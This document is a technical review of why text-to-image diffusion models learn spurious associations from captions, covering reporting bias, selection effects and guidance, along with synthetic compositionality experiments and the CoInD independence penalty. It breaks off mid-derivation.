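# Spurious correlations in text-image training, and whether explicit concept representations reduce them

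## When is an association learned from captions spurious?

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Developers train these models on pictures paired with captions, usually hundreds of millions or billions of pairs gathered from the web. The model learns what a horse looks like and how a sky looks at dusk. It also learns which things tend to appear together, such as ducks and water, polar bears and snow, or dragons and fire. Some of these associations lead the model to add things the prompt doesn't mention, and sometimes things that are incompatible with it. Researchers usually call such an association a spurious correlation or spurious association, though they disagree about how much the word "spurious" should cover.

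### How the models learn from captions

In the common design, a text encoder turns the words of the prompt into vectors of numbers, known as embeddings, and an image generator uses them to produce the picture.

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP, which contains one of the best-known text encoders, on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for pictures and one for text. For each batch of N pairs, training adjusts both encoders so that the N true pairs get similar vectors and the N² − N false pairings get dissimilar ones. A caption's vector therefore ends up close to the vectors of the kind of picture it accompanies. This matching requires little grammar, and later researchers found CLIP largely insensitive to word order. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than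 You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers have since moved to larger language models, first T5 and then models such as Qwen.

The image generator is typically a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures. In the version that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, proposed, a separate network first compresses each training picture into a smaller array z. The training procedure then picks a random step t, mixes in a corresponding amount of random noise ε, and hands the network the noisy array z_t together with t and the encoded caption τ(y). The network has to predict the noise. Its loss, the quantity that training drives down, is the average squared error of that prediction:

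$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

To generate a picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step, using the user's prompt in place of the caption. Most systems also apply a form of guidance proposed in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022). The sampler compares the noise predictions with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. This improves quality but reduces variety.

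The loss is minimised by predicting the average noise compatible with the noisy picture and its caption. A network that does this perfectly will generate pictures with the same frequencies as the training pictures that carry that caption, which means it samples from p(image | caption). The loss does not distinguish what the caption refers to from what often appears with it. If most pictures captioned "fish" show water, predicting water lowers the error, so the network learns to do so.

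### Correlation and intervention

Let a and b be concepts, meaning nameable aspects of a scene such as an object, a colour or a setting. The conditional frequency p(b | a) is how often b appears among the images that contain a. The interventional frequency p(b | do(a)) is how often b would appear if someone intervened to set a. The interventional frequency requires a structural causal model, which is a graph of variables with an equation giving each variable's value in terms of its causes. *Do* replaces the equation for a with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. *Causality-Encoded Diffusion Models for Interventional Sampling and Edge Inference* (2026) notes that the result generally differs from the conditional.

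Suppose, to use invented figures, that 90% of fish pictures show water, against 20% of all pictures. Suppose also that the presence of water affects whether fish appear, and not the reverse. Then p(water | fish) is 0.9, but p(water | do(fish)) is only 0.2, because putting a fish in a scene does not add water to it.

*CausalGAN* (2017) gave a face-image generator a causal graph in which being male is a cause of having a mustache. Nearly everyone with a mustache in the training data is a man, so sampling faces *conditional* on a mustache produced only men. When the researchers *set* the mustache to present, the probability that a face was male stayed at its overall value of 0.42, and the generator produced women with mustaches, a combination that never appeared in its training data.

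Whether an association is spurious depends partly on the direction of causation. *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (2020) uses images of digits in which the thickness of the stroke influences its brightness. Observing that a stroke is bright changes the probability that it is thick, but setting its brightness does not change its thickness. Setting the thickness, however, gives the same distribution of brightness as observing that thickness. In general, when a causes b and nothing else connects them, p(b | a) is the distribution of b that setting a would produce, so the correlation is not spurious.

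A hidden common cause can also make an association differ from the effect of an intervention. In an experiment with pairs of coloured digits, *Conditional Generative Models are Sufficient to Sample from Any Causal Effect Estimand* (2024) reports that an ordinary conditional model given a red first digit mostly made the second one red, green or blue. Under an intervention on the first digit, the second took any of six colours with almost equal probability. Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *CoInD*, base their whole analysis on the assumption that attributes vary independently in the world, but that some unobserved factor, such as how people selected the samples, makes them correlated in the training set. That assumption is safe for the colour of a digit but much less obviously right for animals and their habitats.

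In the strict statistical sense, a correlation between a and b is spurious to the extent that p(b | a) differs from p(b | do(a)). Machine learning papers rarely use the word this way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, examined 287 papers on spurious correlations and found a causal definition in 12. Far more called a correlation spurious because it fails on new data (126 papers) or is irrelevant to the task (104). Other reasons were that it causes social or medical harm (80) or that a human would not rely on it (53). A correlation can be spurious by one of these standards but not by another. For example, the range of the tides and the brightness of the night sky both depend on the phase of the moon, so their correlation is spurious in the strict sense, but it is stable and useful for prediction.

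A workable definition of a spurious association in text-to-image models has to refer to the prompt. A learned association is spurious if asking for one concept changes another that the prompt's meaning leaves open or specifies differently.

### Captions as effects, prompts as causes

These models are so exposed to the problem because the order of picture and caption is reversed between training and use. In training, the scene comes first, then the picture, then the caption. *See or Guess* (2024), a paper on automatic captioning, draws this process as a causal graph in which the picture and the earlier words influence each new word. A caption is therefore evidence about a picture that already exists, including the parts nobody described. For example, a picture captioned "a fish" probably also shows water.

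When the model is used, the order is reversed, because the user writes the prompt first and the model generates the picture from it. Typing "a mustache" is an intervention, at least on the text, and the user may well want only the mustache to change. But the model has fitted p(image | caption), so it treats the prompt as a caption and also generates whatever usually went with that caption in training. Treating the prompt as an intervention and treating it as a caption give the same result only when what a caption omits is statistically independent of what it mentions.

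Users do not always want the interventional answer. Under the invented figures above, a model that applied *do* literally would show the fish in a dry place in four out of five images, which hardly anyone who types "a fish" wants.

### Hard cases

A model asked for a fish on a desk may draw a fish underwater. The association between fish and water is spurious here on any reasonable reading, because it overrode the setting given in the prompt. *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues, 2025) collects similar failures. A request for a butterfly in a bee's hive often gives a butterfly on a flower, and a woman "writing with a dart" is still shown with a pen. The paper calls the conflict a contextual contradiction, in which the model associates concept A with concept C, but the prompt pairs A with a concept B that rules out C. A model that had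 learned p(image | caption) perfectly would not make this error, because pictures accurately captioned as a fish on a desk show a desk. The model has instead applied an association from many ordinary fish captions to a caption with few or no examples.

The same watery picture is harder to judge when the prompt was only "a fish". Huberman and colleagues observe that "a duck" almost always comes with a water background, and they consider such priors often helpful. By contrast, Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, count any attribute, object or relation that the prompt does not imply as a hallucination. Their examples include a horse that always has a rider and a wedding cake that is always white and tiered.

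No picture could satisfy their rule if it were applied literally. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (2022) points out that a description of reasonable length must omit most of what is visible, from the light source to the surface of the carpet. The prompt set behind *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) deliberately leaves out gender, clothing colour, viewpoint and time of day to study how a model fills them in. A model has to fill in missing details somehow, and even putting a fish against a blank background is a choice.

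Arguably, the prompt's meaning also doesn't really leave the setting free, because people seldom write down the obvious. *GRADE* (2024) sampled web captions that mention a thing without a given attribute and found that the pictures typically shared the most common value of that attribute, so a plain "banana" went with a yellow one. Someone who types "banana" is probably relying on the same convention. The disagreement is therefore about what a word means when used without modifiers, which a causal graph cannot settle. The link from fish to water is best seen as a spurious association in the causal sense, but drawing the fish in water is not an error when the prompt gives no setting. The link becomes a fault when the model still draws water after being instructed otherwise.

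*DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tests separately whether a model varies an attribute by default and whether it can produce a particular value on request. The benchmark has 930 plain prompts, such as "A table in a living room", and 14,641 versions that name an attribute. Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older model, rarely varied the colour of a refrigerator by default but could produce different colours when asked. A model that draws a fish in water by default but on a desk when asked likewise has a narrow default that users can override.

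If a model always draws a doctor as a man, the association is spurious, even if the model will draw a woman on request. Unlike "banana", which conventionally implies a colour, "doctor" does not imply a sex, so the prompt leaves the person's sex open. Making someone a doctor also does not change their sex, so p(man | do(doctor)) is the share of men in the population.

The size of such a skew depends on what it is compared with. Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, ran an object detector over generated pictures to estimate how often each concept appears for a given prompt. Across a set of professions, about 72% of the pictures showed men, against 53% in US labour statistics. The labour figure is itself a conditional frequency shaped by history, so matching it would not make the association causal. A model that always draws a man fails against both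 the labour figure and an even split. For milder skews, the result depends on the baseline, and choosing one is partly a value judgement. Comparing near-synonyms avoids most of this problem. In the same paper, "jogging" produced women in roughly 60% of pictures, while "running" produced men in about 80%.

The last hard case is a colour on the wrong object, as when a prompt for a red cube and a blue sphere yields a blue cube and a red sphere. Both colours were in the prompt, and cubes are not usually blue, so a learned correlation may not be the cause. The model has failed at binding, which means matching each adjective to its noun. Spingarn and colleagues found that the image generator does much of this matching. They replaced each word's embedding with an average over unrelated sentences that had the same word in the same position, which removed all the information the encoder had added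 about the rest of the prompt. Three recent models still produced pictures that an automated judge rated about as highly as the normal ones, even on prompts that test binding. The generators were evidently using word identity and word order to match adjectives to nouns.

*Spurious Correlations in Diffusion Models and How to Fix Them*, a workshop abstract on the CoInD method, defines spuriousness in generative models by whether they compose attributes faithfully. A binding error would therefore count as spurious. This definition is convenient for scoring, but it groups together failures that have different causes and probably need different fixes. Swapping the attributes in a prompt helps to tell these failures apart. If a model confuses the colours equally often in both arrangements, correlation is a poor explanation. If it handles a yellow banana beside a purple cup but turns a purple banana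 yellow, a correlation in the training data is the likely cause.

### Concept variables and what they might achieve

An ordinary diffusion model spreads whatever it has learned about fish and water across millions of weights, with no component designated for "setting" or "object". Some researchers therefore add concept variables, which are designated parts of the model's internal state, each meant to carry the value of one concept. The variables may come from human labels, from a causal graph that links the concepts, or from a procedure that searches for a small set of recurring features. The appeal is that if "water" had its own variable, a user could set it directly, and the word "fish" would no longer determine its value.

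Three claims tend to travel together in this work, and each needs its own evidence.

- **Control.** Changing the variable changes its concept in the picture and leaves the others as they were.
- **Match to real factors.** The variable corresponds to something that actually varied when the images came about, and not to a blend such as fish-plus-water. Whether data can ever establish this is the problem of identifiability.
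- **Fewer errors when correlations break.** On prompts like the fish on the desk, the model goes wrong less often than an ordinary one.

Even if one of these claims is true, the next may be false. A "water" control may work smoothly on typical fish pictures but actually adjust blueness and blur, in which case it will fail on a blue desk. A model may have the right variables and still draw the desk badly, because the part that turns variables into pixels was never trained on a picture of a fish on a desk. More varied data alone can also improve an ordinary model on such prompts, so the third claim has to be tested by comparing both kinds of model after training them on the same pictures.

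## Why does training on image-caption pairs produce these associations?

A text-to-image model learns to draw whatever usually accompanies a caption. Its associations therefore depend on which pictures people take, which of those reach the training set, and how people caption them. Captions leave out what is usual, some combinations of concepts never occur, and outside factors determine which pictures and captions exist. Guidance, which is applied only during image generation, then strengthens many of these associations.

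### Captions omit what is usual

People often leave the obvious unwritten, a habit researchers call reporting bias. *Towards reporting bias in visual-language datasets* (2023) defines it as a tendency to under-report the information one has. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) roughly measured it in 500 photographs with very detailed labels. Each photograph contained about eight main objects, and a typical caption mentioned 2.7 of them.

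Colour is a convenient case because psychologists have measured how often people mention it. Westerbeek, Koolen and Maes (2015), in *Stored object knowledge and the production of referring expressions*, asked Dutch speakers to describe one object out of six so that a partner could identify it. The object's name was always enough, but speakers still mentioned the colour for 75.3% of atypically coloured objects and 14.3% of typically coloured ones.

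Suppose a training set has 9,900 pictures of red strawberries and 100 of yellow ones, and the captions name the colour for 10% of the red ones and 50% of the yellow ones.

| | Red | Yellow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption names the colour | 990 | 50 | 1,040 |
| Caption leaves it out | 8,910 | 50 | 8,960 |
| Total | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |

Among the captions with no colour, 8,910 of 8,960 (99.4%) belong to red strawberries, so the word "strawberry" alone predicts red very well. Only 50 pairs (0.5% of the total) have a caption that says "yellow strawberry", and these are the only pairs on which drawing a red strawberry despite the word "yellow" raises the loss. If red counts as 1 and yellow as 0, a model that ignores the word "yellow" predicts 0.994 for these pairs, where the correct value is 0. This error is almost the largest possible, but it adds only about 0.005 to the squared error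 averaged over all 10,000 pairs. The word "yellow" also helps only at the noisiest training steps, because at the others enough of the fruit is visible for the network to detect its colour. The result changes little if the invented rates are replaced with those that Westerbeek and colleagues measured, which make the red share 99.7% among captions with no colour and the "yellow strawberry" share 0.75% of all pairs.

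In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) show that a leading image model of the time drew a red strawberry for the prompt "yellow strawberry". They also reproduced the effect in a small synthetic model by hiding the colour word in some of its training captions.

The strawberry calculation counts only captions about strawberries, but a model can also learn "yellow" from other objects. *How Redundant Are Redundant Color Adjectives?* cites earlier findings that people tend to name the colour of a blue cup but not of a yellow banana, so captions for cups should teach colours well. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) leaves colours out of its study of reporting bias for this reason. Black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same black, and models can usually use such words in new combinations. So although the calculation shows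 that training puts little pressure on a model to get yellow strawberries right, the model may still get them right.

Other omissions are harder to make up for. "Before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam", so a model can't transfer much from one to the other. Kamath and colleagues searched LAION-2B, a collection of web pictures with captions, and checked samples by hand. They estimate that about 0.1% of its captions describe a spatial relation and 0.1% describe something as absent. People rarely mention what a picture doesn't show, so the model has hardly ever seen a construction like "a fish, no water" matched to a picture.

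Collecting more captions of the same kind doesn't help, since the new writers leave out the same things. Kamath and colleagues found similar gaps in captions written by language models. But when people captioned the same photographs under the instructions used in two newer datasets, they mentioned counts and positions two to three times as often as under the older dataset's instructions. The researchers tested models that interpret pictures rather than generate them, but both kinds learn from such captions.

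Omission has almost the opposite effect when models are trained only on text. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that the colours language models assign to objects match biased text more closely than they match human perception, and that the models do worst on objects with a single typical colour. Text seldom mentions that colour, so these models may never learn it. When a model is trained on pictures, the colour appears constantly, but the only word paired with it is the object's name.

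### Missing combinations

The strawberry data at least contained some correctly captioned yellow strawberries. Now suppose it contains none, but does contain cups in both colours.

| | "red" | "yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| "cup" | red cups | yellow cups |
| "strawberry" | red strawberries | |

Let *s* be 1 if the caption says "strawberry" and 0 if it says "cup", and let *y* be 1 for "yellow" and 0 for "red". Consider two models that give the following probabilities of drawing a yellow object:

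$$\text{Model A: } y \qquad\qquad \text{Model B: } y(1-s)$$

Suppose the training pairs include red cups, yellow cups and red strawberries, but no yellow strawberries. Model A always draws the colour in the caption. Model B does the same for cups but draws every strawberry red. The two models differ only on yellow strawberries, which A draws yellow and B draws red. The training loss is an average over the training pairs, so both models have exactly the same loss. Their losses would still be equal after adding another million pictures of the three combinations already in the data.

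*Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a peacock eating rice. If the training pictures show peacocks and rice only separately, a model can match the true distribution on everything it has seen and still produce arbitrary results for a prompt that combines them.

Since the loss is the same for both models, the network's design and the course of its training determine which one it learns. If the network can only add up a contribution from each word, its output is α + β*s* + γ*y*, and the three filled cells force α = 0, β = 0 and γ = 1, which is Model A. Model B needs an extra term, −*sy*, for the interaction between the two words. Real image generators can represent such interactions, so they can learn either model, and chance can affect which one they learn. When Park and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on three of four combinations of size and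 colour, some runs learned to produce the fourth almost perfectly and others failed.

Ruling out interactions between concepts would not be a good general solution. Kong and colleagues object that models which add the pixels contributed by each concept can't represent a peacock eating rice, because the beak has to meet the grains. Similarly, a desk changes how a fish should look, since a fish on a desk lies on its side and doesn't swim. Their alternative treats a picture as the product of many small mechanisms arranged in levels. They prove that a new combination is possible if each mechanism receives only kinds of input that it already received in some training picture. Different mechanisms can rely on different pictures, so a model can learn the pecking from a chicken eating rice and the tail from an ordinary peacock. On this account, a model might be able to generate a fish on a desk after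 seeing fish on market slabs and other objects on desks. The result assumes that pictures arise this way and that the model has learned the right mechanisms, and these are strong assumptions for an ordinary image generator.

### Common causes and selection

Some cells are empty because of facts about the world, such as fish living in water. Others are empty or nearly empty because of decisions by photographers, websites and caption writers. These decisions can link two concepts in two ways.

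One is a common cause. Online shops tend to show kettles and shoes against plain white, while travel sites show temples under blue skies. The type of website influences both the object and the background:

$$\text{object} \leftarrow \text{type of website} \rightarrow \text{background}$$

Kettles and white backgrounds go together in the training data because a picture of a kettle probably comes from a shop, and shops use white backgrounds. The kettle doesn't cause the white background, so if nothing else connects the two, the association disappears among pictures from a single type of site.

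The other is selection, in which the two concepts jointly affect whether a picture gets into the data:

$$\text{object} \rightarrow \text{picture kept} \leftarrow \text{setting}$$

Suppose photographers take 1,000 pictures each of fish in water, fish on desks, cups in water and cups on desks, so that object and setting are independent. A photo library keeps 90% of the pictures in which the setting suits the object and 10% of the rest. The library then has 900 pictures of fish in water, 100 of fish on desks, 100 of cups in water and 900 of cups on desks. Water appeared in half of the fish pictures the photographers took, but it appears in 90% of the fish pictures in the library, compared with 50% of all the library's pictures.

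In general, if *a* and *b* are independent before selection, then afterwards

$$p(b \mid a, \text{kept}) \propto p(b)\, p(\text{kept} \mid a, b)$$

The dependence appears because the library selects pictures by the combination of object and setting. If it judged the two separately, the chance of keeping a picture would be the product of one factor for *a* and one for *b*. The factor for *a* would cancel, and *a* and *b* would remain independent.

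Some dependences of this sort are not spurious. *Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses the same graph to describe how parts form a whole. Only certain arrangements of wheels, frame and handlebars count as a bicycle, so the positions of these parts depend on each other in pictures of bicycles. A generator that lost this dependence would draw bicycles with their parts in the wrong places.

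The two graphs require different remedies. A developer who knows which website each picture came from can balance the backgrounds within each type of site. Selection, by contrast, has usually happened before the developer sees any data. Someone who knew the library's rates could restore the original balance by giving each fish-on-desk picture nine times the weight of a fish-in-water picture. But if the library had rejected every fish on a desk, there would be no such pictures to reweight.

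Caption writers also select, because whether they name a colour depends on both the object and its colour:

$$\text{object} \rightarrow \text{colour named?} \leftarrow \text{colour}$$

The omissions in the strawberry example are therefore also a case of selection. Red strawberries make up 99% of all the pictures, but 99.4% of those whose captions omit the colour. The difference is larger when the original skew is milder. If 60% of the strawberries were red, and captions still named the colour for 10% of red strawberries and 50% of the others, red strawberries would account for 73% of the captions that omit the colour.

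### How guidance sharpens a skew

For a prompt *c* and a strength *w*, guidance combines the noise predictions with and without the prompt as follows:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1-w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t) + w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c)$$

Setting *w* = 1 gives ordinary conditional sampling, and larger values mean stronger guidance. Each noise prediction corresponds to the gradient of a log-probability, so adding weighted predictions amounts to multiplying powers of the probabilities. Ideally, the images would then follow what researchers call the tilted distribution:

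$$p_w(x \mid c) \propto p(x)^{1-w}\, p(x \mid c)^{w}$$

The same formula holds for a single yes-or-no attribute *a*, such as the presence of water, if *a* is the only thing about the picture that the prompt affects. In the photo library, *p*(*a*) is 0.5 and *p*(*a* | fish) is 0.9. Because *p*(*a*) is one half, it cancels, and at *w* = 3 the share of fish pictures with water becomes

$$\frac{0.9^3}{0.9^3 + 0.1^3} = \frac{0.729}{0.730} \approx 99.9\%$$

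Fish out of water fall from one picture in ten to one in 730.

Guidance exaggerates the difference that the prompt makes, so it doesn't exaggerate everything that is common. If 90% of all pictures showed water, the share of fish pictures with water would stay at 90%. If 95% did, the formula would reduce it to about 67%. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, observed this pattern with attributes such as gender. Stronger guidance generally increased the share of the majority group, but less so when that share was similar with and without the prompt. Their correction, based on this pattern, replaces the empty prompt with one shifted along the direction for gender until the shares stay nearly constant as *w* changes. Models that earlier methods had balanced at one guidance strength became less balanced at others, so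 *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) recommends auditing a model at several strengths.

The 99.9% figure shows the direction of the effect, but real samplers only approximate the formula behind it. The formula applies to finished pictures, while the sampler combines predictions about noisy ones, and tilting two noisy distributions doesn't give the same result as adding noise to a tilted one. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) gives an example where the picture is a single number with variance 2 overall and variance 1 given the prompt. At *w* = 3, the tilted distribution has variance 0.5. The paper's formulas give a variance of about 0.39 for a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step and 0.25 for a deterministic one, so both samplers concentrate the results more than the tilted distribution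 does.

*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) also proves that guidance does not sample from the tilted distribution. In the settings it covers, stronger guidance moves samples towards the edge of what the prompt allows, and if the learned predictions contain any error, strong enough guidance moves samples past that edge. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a similar mismatch for models that fill in masked tokens instead of removing noise.

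*Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) gives a theoretical account of how rarer kinds of picture get lost. It assumes that the pictures fitting a prompt form several clusters of different sizes. Early in sampling, when the picture is mostly noise, guidance pulls it towards an average that the largest cluster dominates. The clusters then separate, and each sample moves to the one whose region it is in. Smaller clusters keep their regions however strong the guidance is, but by then few samples are close enough to reach them. This suggests weakening guidance at the start, and in the paper's experiments, varying the strength over time improved both quality and diversity.

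In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derive an exact formula for another simplified case. It predicts that guidance favours pictures resembling the one the sampler would produce from a starting noise of zero. They tested this on FLUX-Klein-9B, a text-to-image model, using prompts that gave a nearly even split at *w* = 1, for example between a subject facing left and one facing right. As guidance increased, the predicted version became more common, but the other version didn't disappear.

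These results differ from the tilted formula's predictions, with a larger shift than predicted in one case and a smaller shift in the other. If left and right are equally common with and without the prompt, the formula predicts no change, yet the sampler developed a preference. For an attribute that the prompt makes more likely, the share predicted by the formula approaches 100% as *w* grows, but the collapse that Pfrommer and colleagues describe has a limit.

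### Is a faithful copy of the data an error?

A model that reproduces the conditional frequencies in its data is arguably not making a mistake, because its developers trained it to do exactly that.

This defence applies to what a model draws when the prompt leaves something open, but it doesn't cover all of the failures. A red strawberry drawn for "yellow strawberry" contradicts the data, as does a fish drawn underwater when the prompt puts it on a desk. An empty cell has no frequencies to reproduce, and guidance is designed to depart from the learned frequencies.

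Even there, users don't write prompts the way people write captions. Unlike a caption, a prompt doesn't describe an existing picture, so leaving out the colour reveals much less about it. In the milder example above, a model that copied the captions perfectly would draw red strawberries 73% of the time, although only 60% of the photographed strawberries were red. As with the pictures of doctors, the share it should draw depends on the choice of baseline.

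Users' prompts also differ from training captions, because people often use image generators to make pictures that are hard to find. A model that ignores the word "yellow" gets 0.5% of the strawberry pairs in training wrong. If one in five strawberry prompts from users asks for a yellow strawberry, the same model gets 20% of the strawberry prompts wrong.

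## Can an ordinary diffusion model separate correlated concepts?

The training loss doesn't determine whether a network trained without pictures of yellow strawberries can draw one, so researchers have to test it. Such tests are hard to interpret with web data, because nobody has a complete list of the concepts or combinations it contains. Several groups have therefore trained small diffusion models on simple artificial pictures, leaving out chosen combinations and then testing whether the models could generate them. These models have no explicit concept variables, but most receive a clean label for each concept instead of a caption, which makes their task easier than a text-to-image model's.

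### Shapes, colours and sizes

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) used pictures of a single circle or triangle, red or blue, large or small. They replaced captions with a code of three binary digits, so that no text encoder could confuse the concepts. The 5,000 training pictures covered four of the eight combinations: a large red circle, and the three objects that differ from it in one property. The researchers then used classifiers for shape, colour and size to score the model's pictures of the other four. The score was the product of the probabilities that the classifiers assigned to the requested shape, colour and size.

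The model learned the missing combinations closest to the training set first. A combination's distance is the number of properties in which it differs from the nearest training example. By the 4th pass through the data, the model drew roughly the right shapes and sizes, but until about the 10th it made most objects red, the more common colour in training. Blue appeared in combinations at distance one around the 20th pass. The small blue triangle, at distance two, appeared suddenly around the 40th.

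Part of that suddenness comes from the scoring. A model that gets each of three properties right half the time scores 12.5% on the product, and one that gets each right 90% of the time scores 73%. If a model has a chance *p* of learning each ability at every step, the chance that it has learned all *n* of them after *t* steps is

$$\left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n$$

which stays near zero for longer, and then climbs more steeply, as *n* grows. In the experiment colour was the last property to arrive, and it held back the whole score. So a model that draws a small blue triangle wrongly may lack only one of the three abilities, and may simply need more training.

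More training didn't always help. In another version, the only small objects in the training set were blue triangles, and the model drew small triangles when Okawa and colleagues asked for small circles of either colour. As in the strawberry example, more than one solution fitted the training pictures, and the network learned a wrong one. Further training on large blue triangles didn't correct the error, and further training on small circles made the model forget colours and shapes it had learned.

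The amount of data needed also differed between concepts. About ten pictures of large blue circles were enough for the model to start changing colours, but it needed more pictures to start changing shapes. With photographs of celebrities labelled by gender, smile and hair colour, the order of learning was roughly the same, with one exception that the researchers attribute to the larger number of women in the data.

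### Abilities that plain prompting misses

Park and colleagues followed the same kind of model through training in what they call concept space, an abstract space with one axis for each independent concept. The pictures that a model draws for one prompt have a position in this space, and the position moves as training proceeds. They also define the concept signal, which measures how much the picture changes when one concept changes. If *G* is the process that turns the concept values *z* into a picture, the signal of concept *i* is

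$$\sigma_i = \left|\frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial z_i}\right|$$

The training set had 2,048 pictures each of large red, large blue and small red circles, and the model was tested on small blue ones. Choosing a red and a blue that contrast more strengthened the colour signal, and making the small circles smaller relative to the large ones strengthened the size signal. With a stronger signal, the model needed fewer training steps to reach 80% accuracy on the missing combination.

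When one signal was much stronger than the other, the model first generated the wrong combination. If size was more conspicuous than colour, a request for a small blue circle produced small red ones, which the model had seen in training. Later in training, the outputs turned sharply towards small blue circles. Stopping before this turn would give the impression that the model can't separate colour from size. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* also reports that diffusion models trained on correlated features generate new combinations of them at particular training intervals.

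Park and colleagues suspected that the model had already separated the two concepts at the turn, before it could respond properly to the prompt. They took copies of the model saved throughout training and tried two other ways of requesting a small blue circle. One added vectors for the desired concepts to the model's internal encoding of the prompt. The other exaggerated the colour in the input, for example by changing its RGB values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). With either method, all five runs succeeded from about 6,000 training steps, whereas the runs that succeeded with plain prompting needed about 8,000.

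The same pushes failed on copies from before the turn, so a hard push is not enough by itself to make a network draw a small blue circle. Park and colleagues also put the prompt-encoding component from the end of training into earlier copies, which then succeeded from about the same point in training. The image-drawing part had evidently learned the combination by then, and the remaining training mostly connected the prompt to it.

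In one test on celebrity photographs, the training data contained no women with hats. Plain prompting never produced this combination in two million training steps, but interventions on the model's internal encoding began to produce it at around 500,000.

The experiment on hidden colour words comes closer to real captions. Park and colleagues trained a model on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, and removed the word "red" from a share of the red-triangle prompts. With no words removed, the model learned to draw blue triangles, which were absent from its training data. As the share rose, the triangles it drew for "blue triangle" turned purple, and when "red" was always missing, they came out red. The model had learned red as part of the meaning of "triangle", as with "strawberry".

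When the word was omitted 50% of the time, plain prompting still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps, while exaggerating the colour gave full accuracy after about 1,000. At that rate, omission had mainly damaged the link between the word and an ability the model had. It is not known whether the same is true of yellow strawberries in a large text-to-image model. Park and colleagues point out that the concepts they studied are simple, whereas real ones are often hierarchical or relational.

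### Measuring whether concepts are independent

Gaudi and colleagues test whether a model has learned what each concept contributes separately, so that a user can combine or exclude concepts at will. Producing a correct picture when a prompt names two concepts together is not enough to show this.

As in guidance, their method combines noise predictions, here written as the score *s*(*x*, *c*), the gradient of the log-probability of a noisy picture *x* given a condition *c*. To combine a digit *d* with a colour *k*, the sampler adds their separate contributions to the score without any condition:

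$$s(x) + \left[s(x,d)-s(x)\right] + \left[s(x,k)-s(x)\right]$$

The formula is right for a finished picture if digit and colour are independent given the picture, that is, if *p*(*d*, *k* | *x*) = *p*(*d* | *x*) *p*(*k* | *x*). Gaudi and colleagues measure violations of this condition by using the diffusion model as a classifier, since it should predict the noise best when given the correct label. They compare the model's joint probabilities for digit and colour with the product of its separate probabilities for each, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions match.

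The models were trained on handwritten digits in ten colours, using three different training sets. The first contained all 100 combinations equally often. The second also contained all 100, but each digit appeared in one of two favoured colours in half of its images. The third contained only 19 combinations, with two colours for most digits. The last row of the table covers only combinations absent from training.

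| Combinations in training | Correct, both concepts in one condition | Correct, separate scores added | The same with the CoInD penalty | Divergence, without and with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100, equally often | 99.98% | 98.15% | 99.99% | 0.16, 0.10 |
| All 100, unequally | 99.98% | 86.10% | 99.95% | 0.30, 0.15 |
| 19 of 100 | 33.14% | 7.40% | 52.38% | 2.75, 1.17 |

The divergence between two distributions, as usually defined, can't exceed 1 bit, so the value of 2.75 must be on some other scale and is useful mainly for comparing the models. As Gaudi and colleagues stress, the violation exists even when every combination is equally common, but it is small, since 98% of the pictures are correct.

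In the unequal training set, the model draws every combination almost perfectly when it receives both labels, but it has learned the wrong thing about each label alone. Its pictures for a digit reflect the colours that accompanied the digit in training:

$$p_{\text{train}}(x \mid d) = \sum_k p(x \mid d,k)\; p_{\text{train}}(k \mid d)$$

If digit and colour vary independently in the world, the last factor should be *p*(*k*). Because it isn't, the score for "4" pulls samples towards the usual colours of a 4, even when the sampler adds the score for a different colour.

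### Deriving the penalty

CoInD adds a term to the training loss that discourages this dependence. The derivation starts from independence given the picture, which Bayes' rule turns into a statement about pictures with a full set of conditions *c*:

$$p(x \mid c) = \frac{p(x)}{p(c)} \prod_i \frac{p(x \mid c_i)\,p(c_i)}{p(x)}$$

The right-hand side contains only single-concept distributions of pictures, which are what the sampler adds up. Let *q*<sub>θ</sub> be the model's version of that side, and *p*<sub>θ</sub> its distribution when it receives all the conditions together. Training should bring *q*<sub>θ</sub> close to the true distribution *p*. With the Wasserstein distance *W*₂ as the measure of closeness, the triangle inequality gives

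$$W_2(p, q_\theta) \;\le\; W_2(p, p_\theta) + W_2(p_\theta, q_\theta)$$

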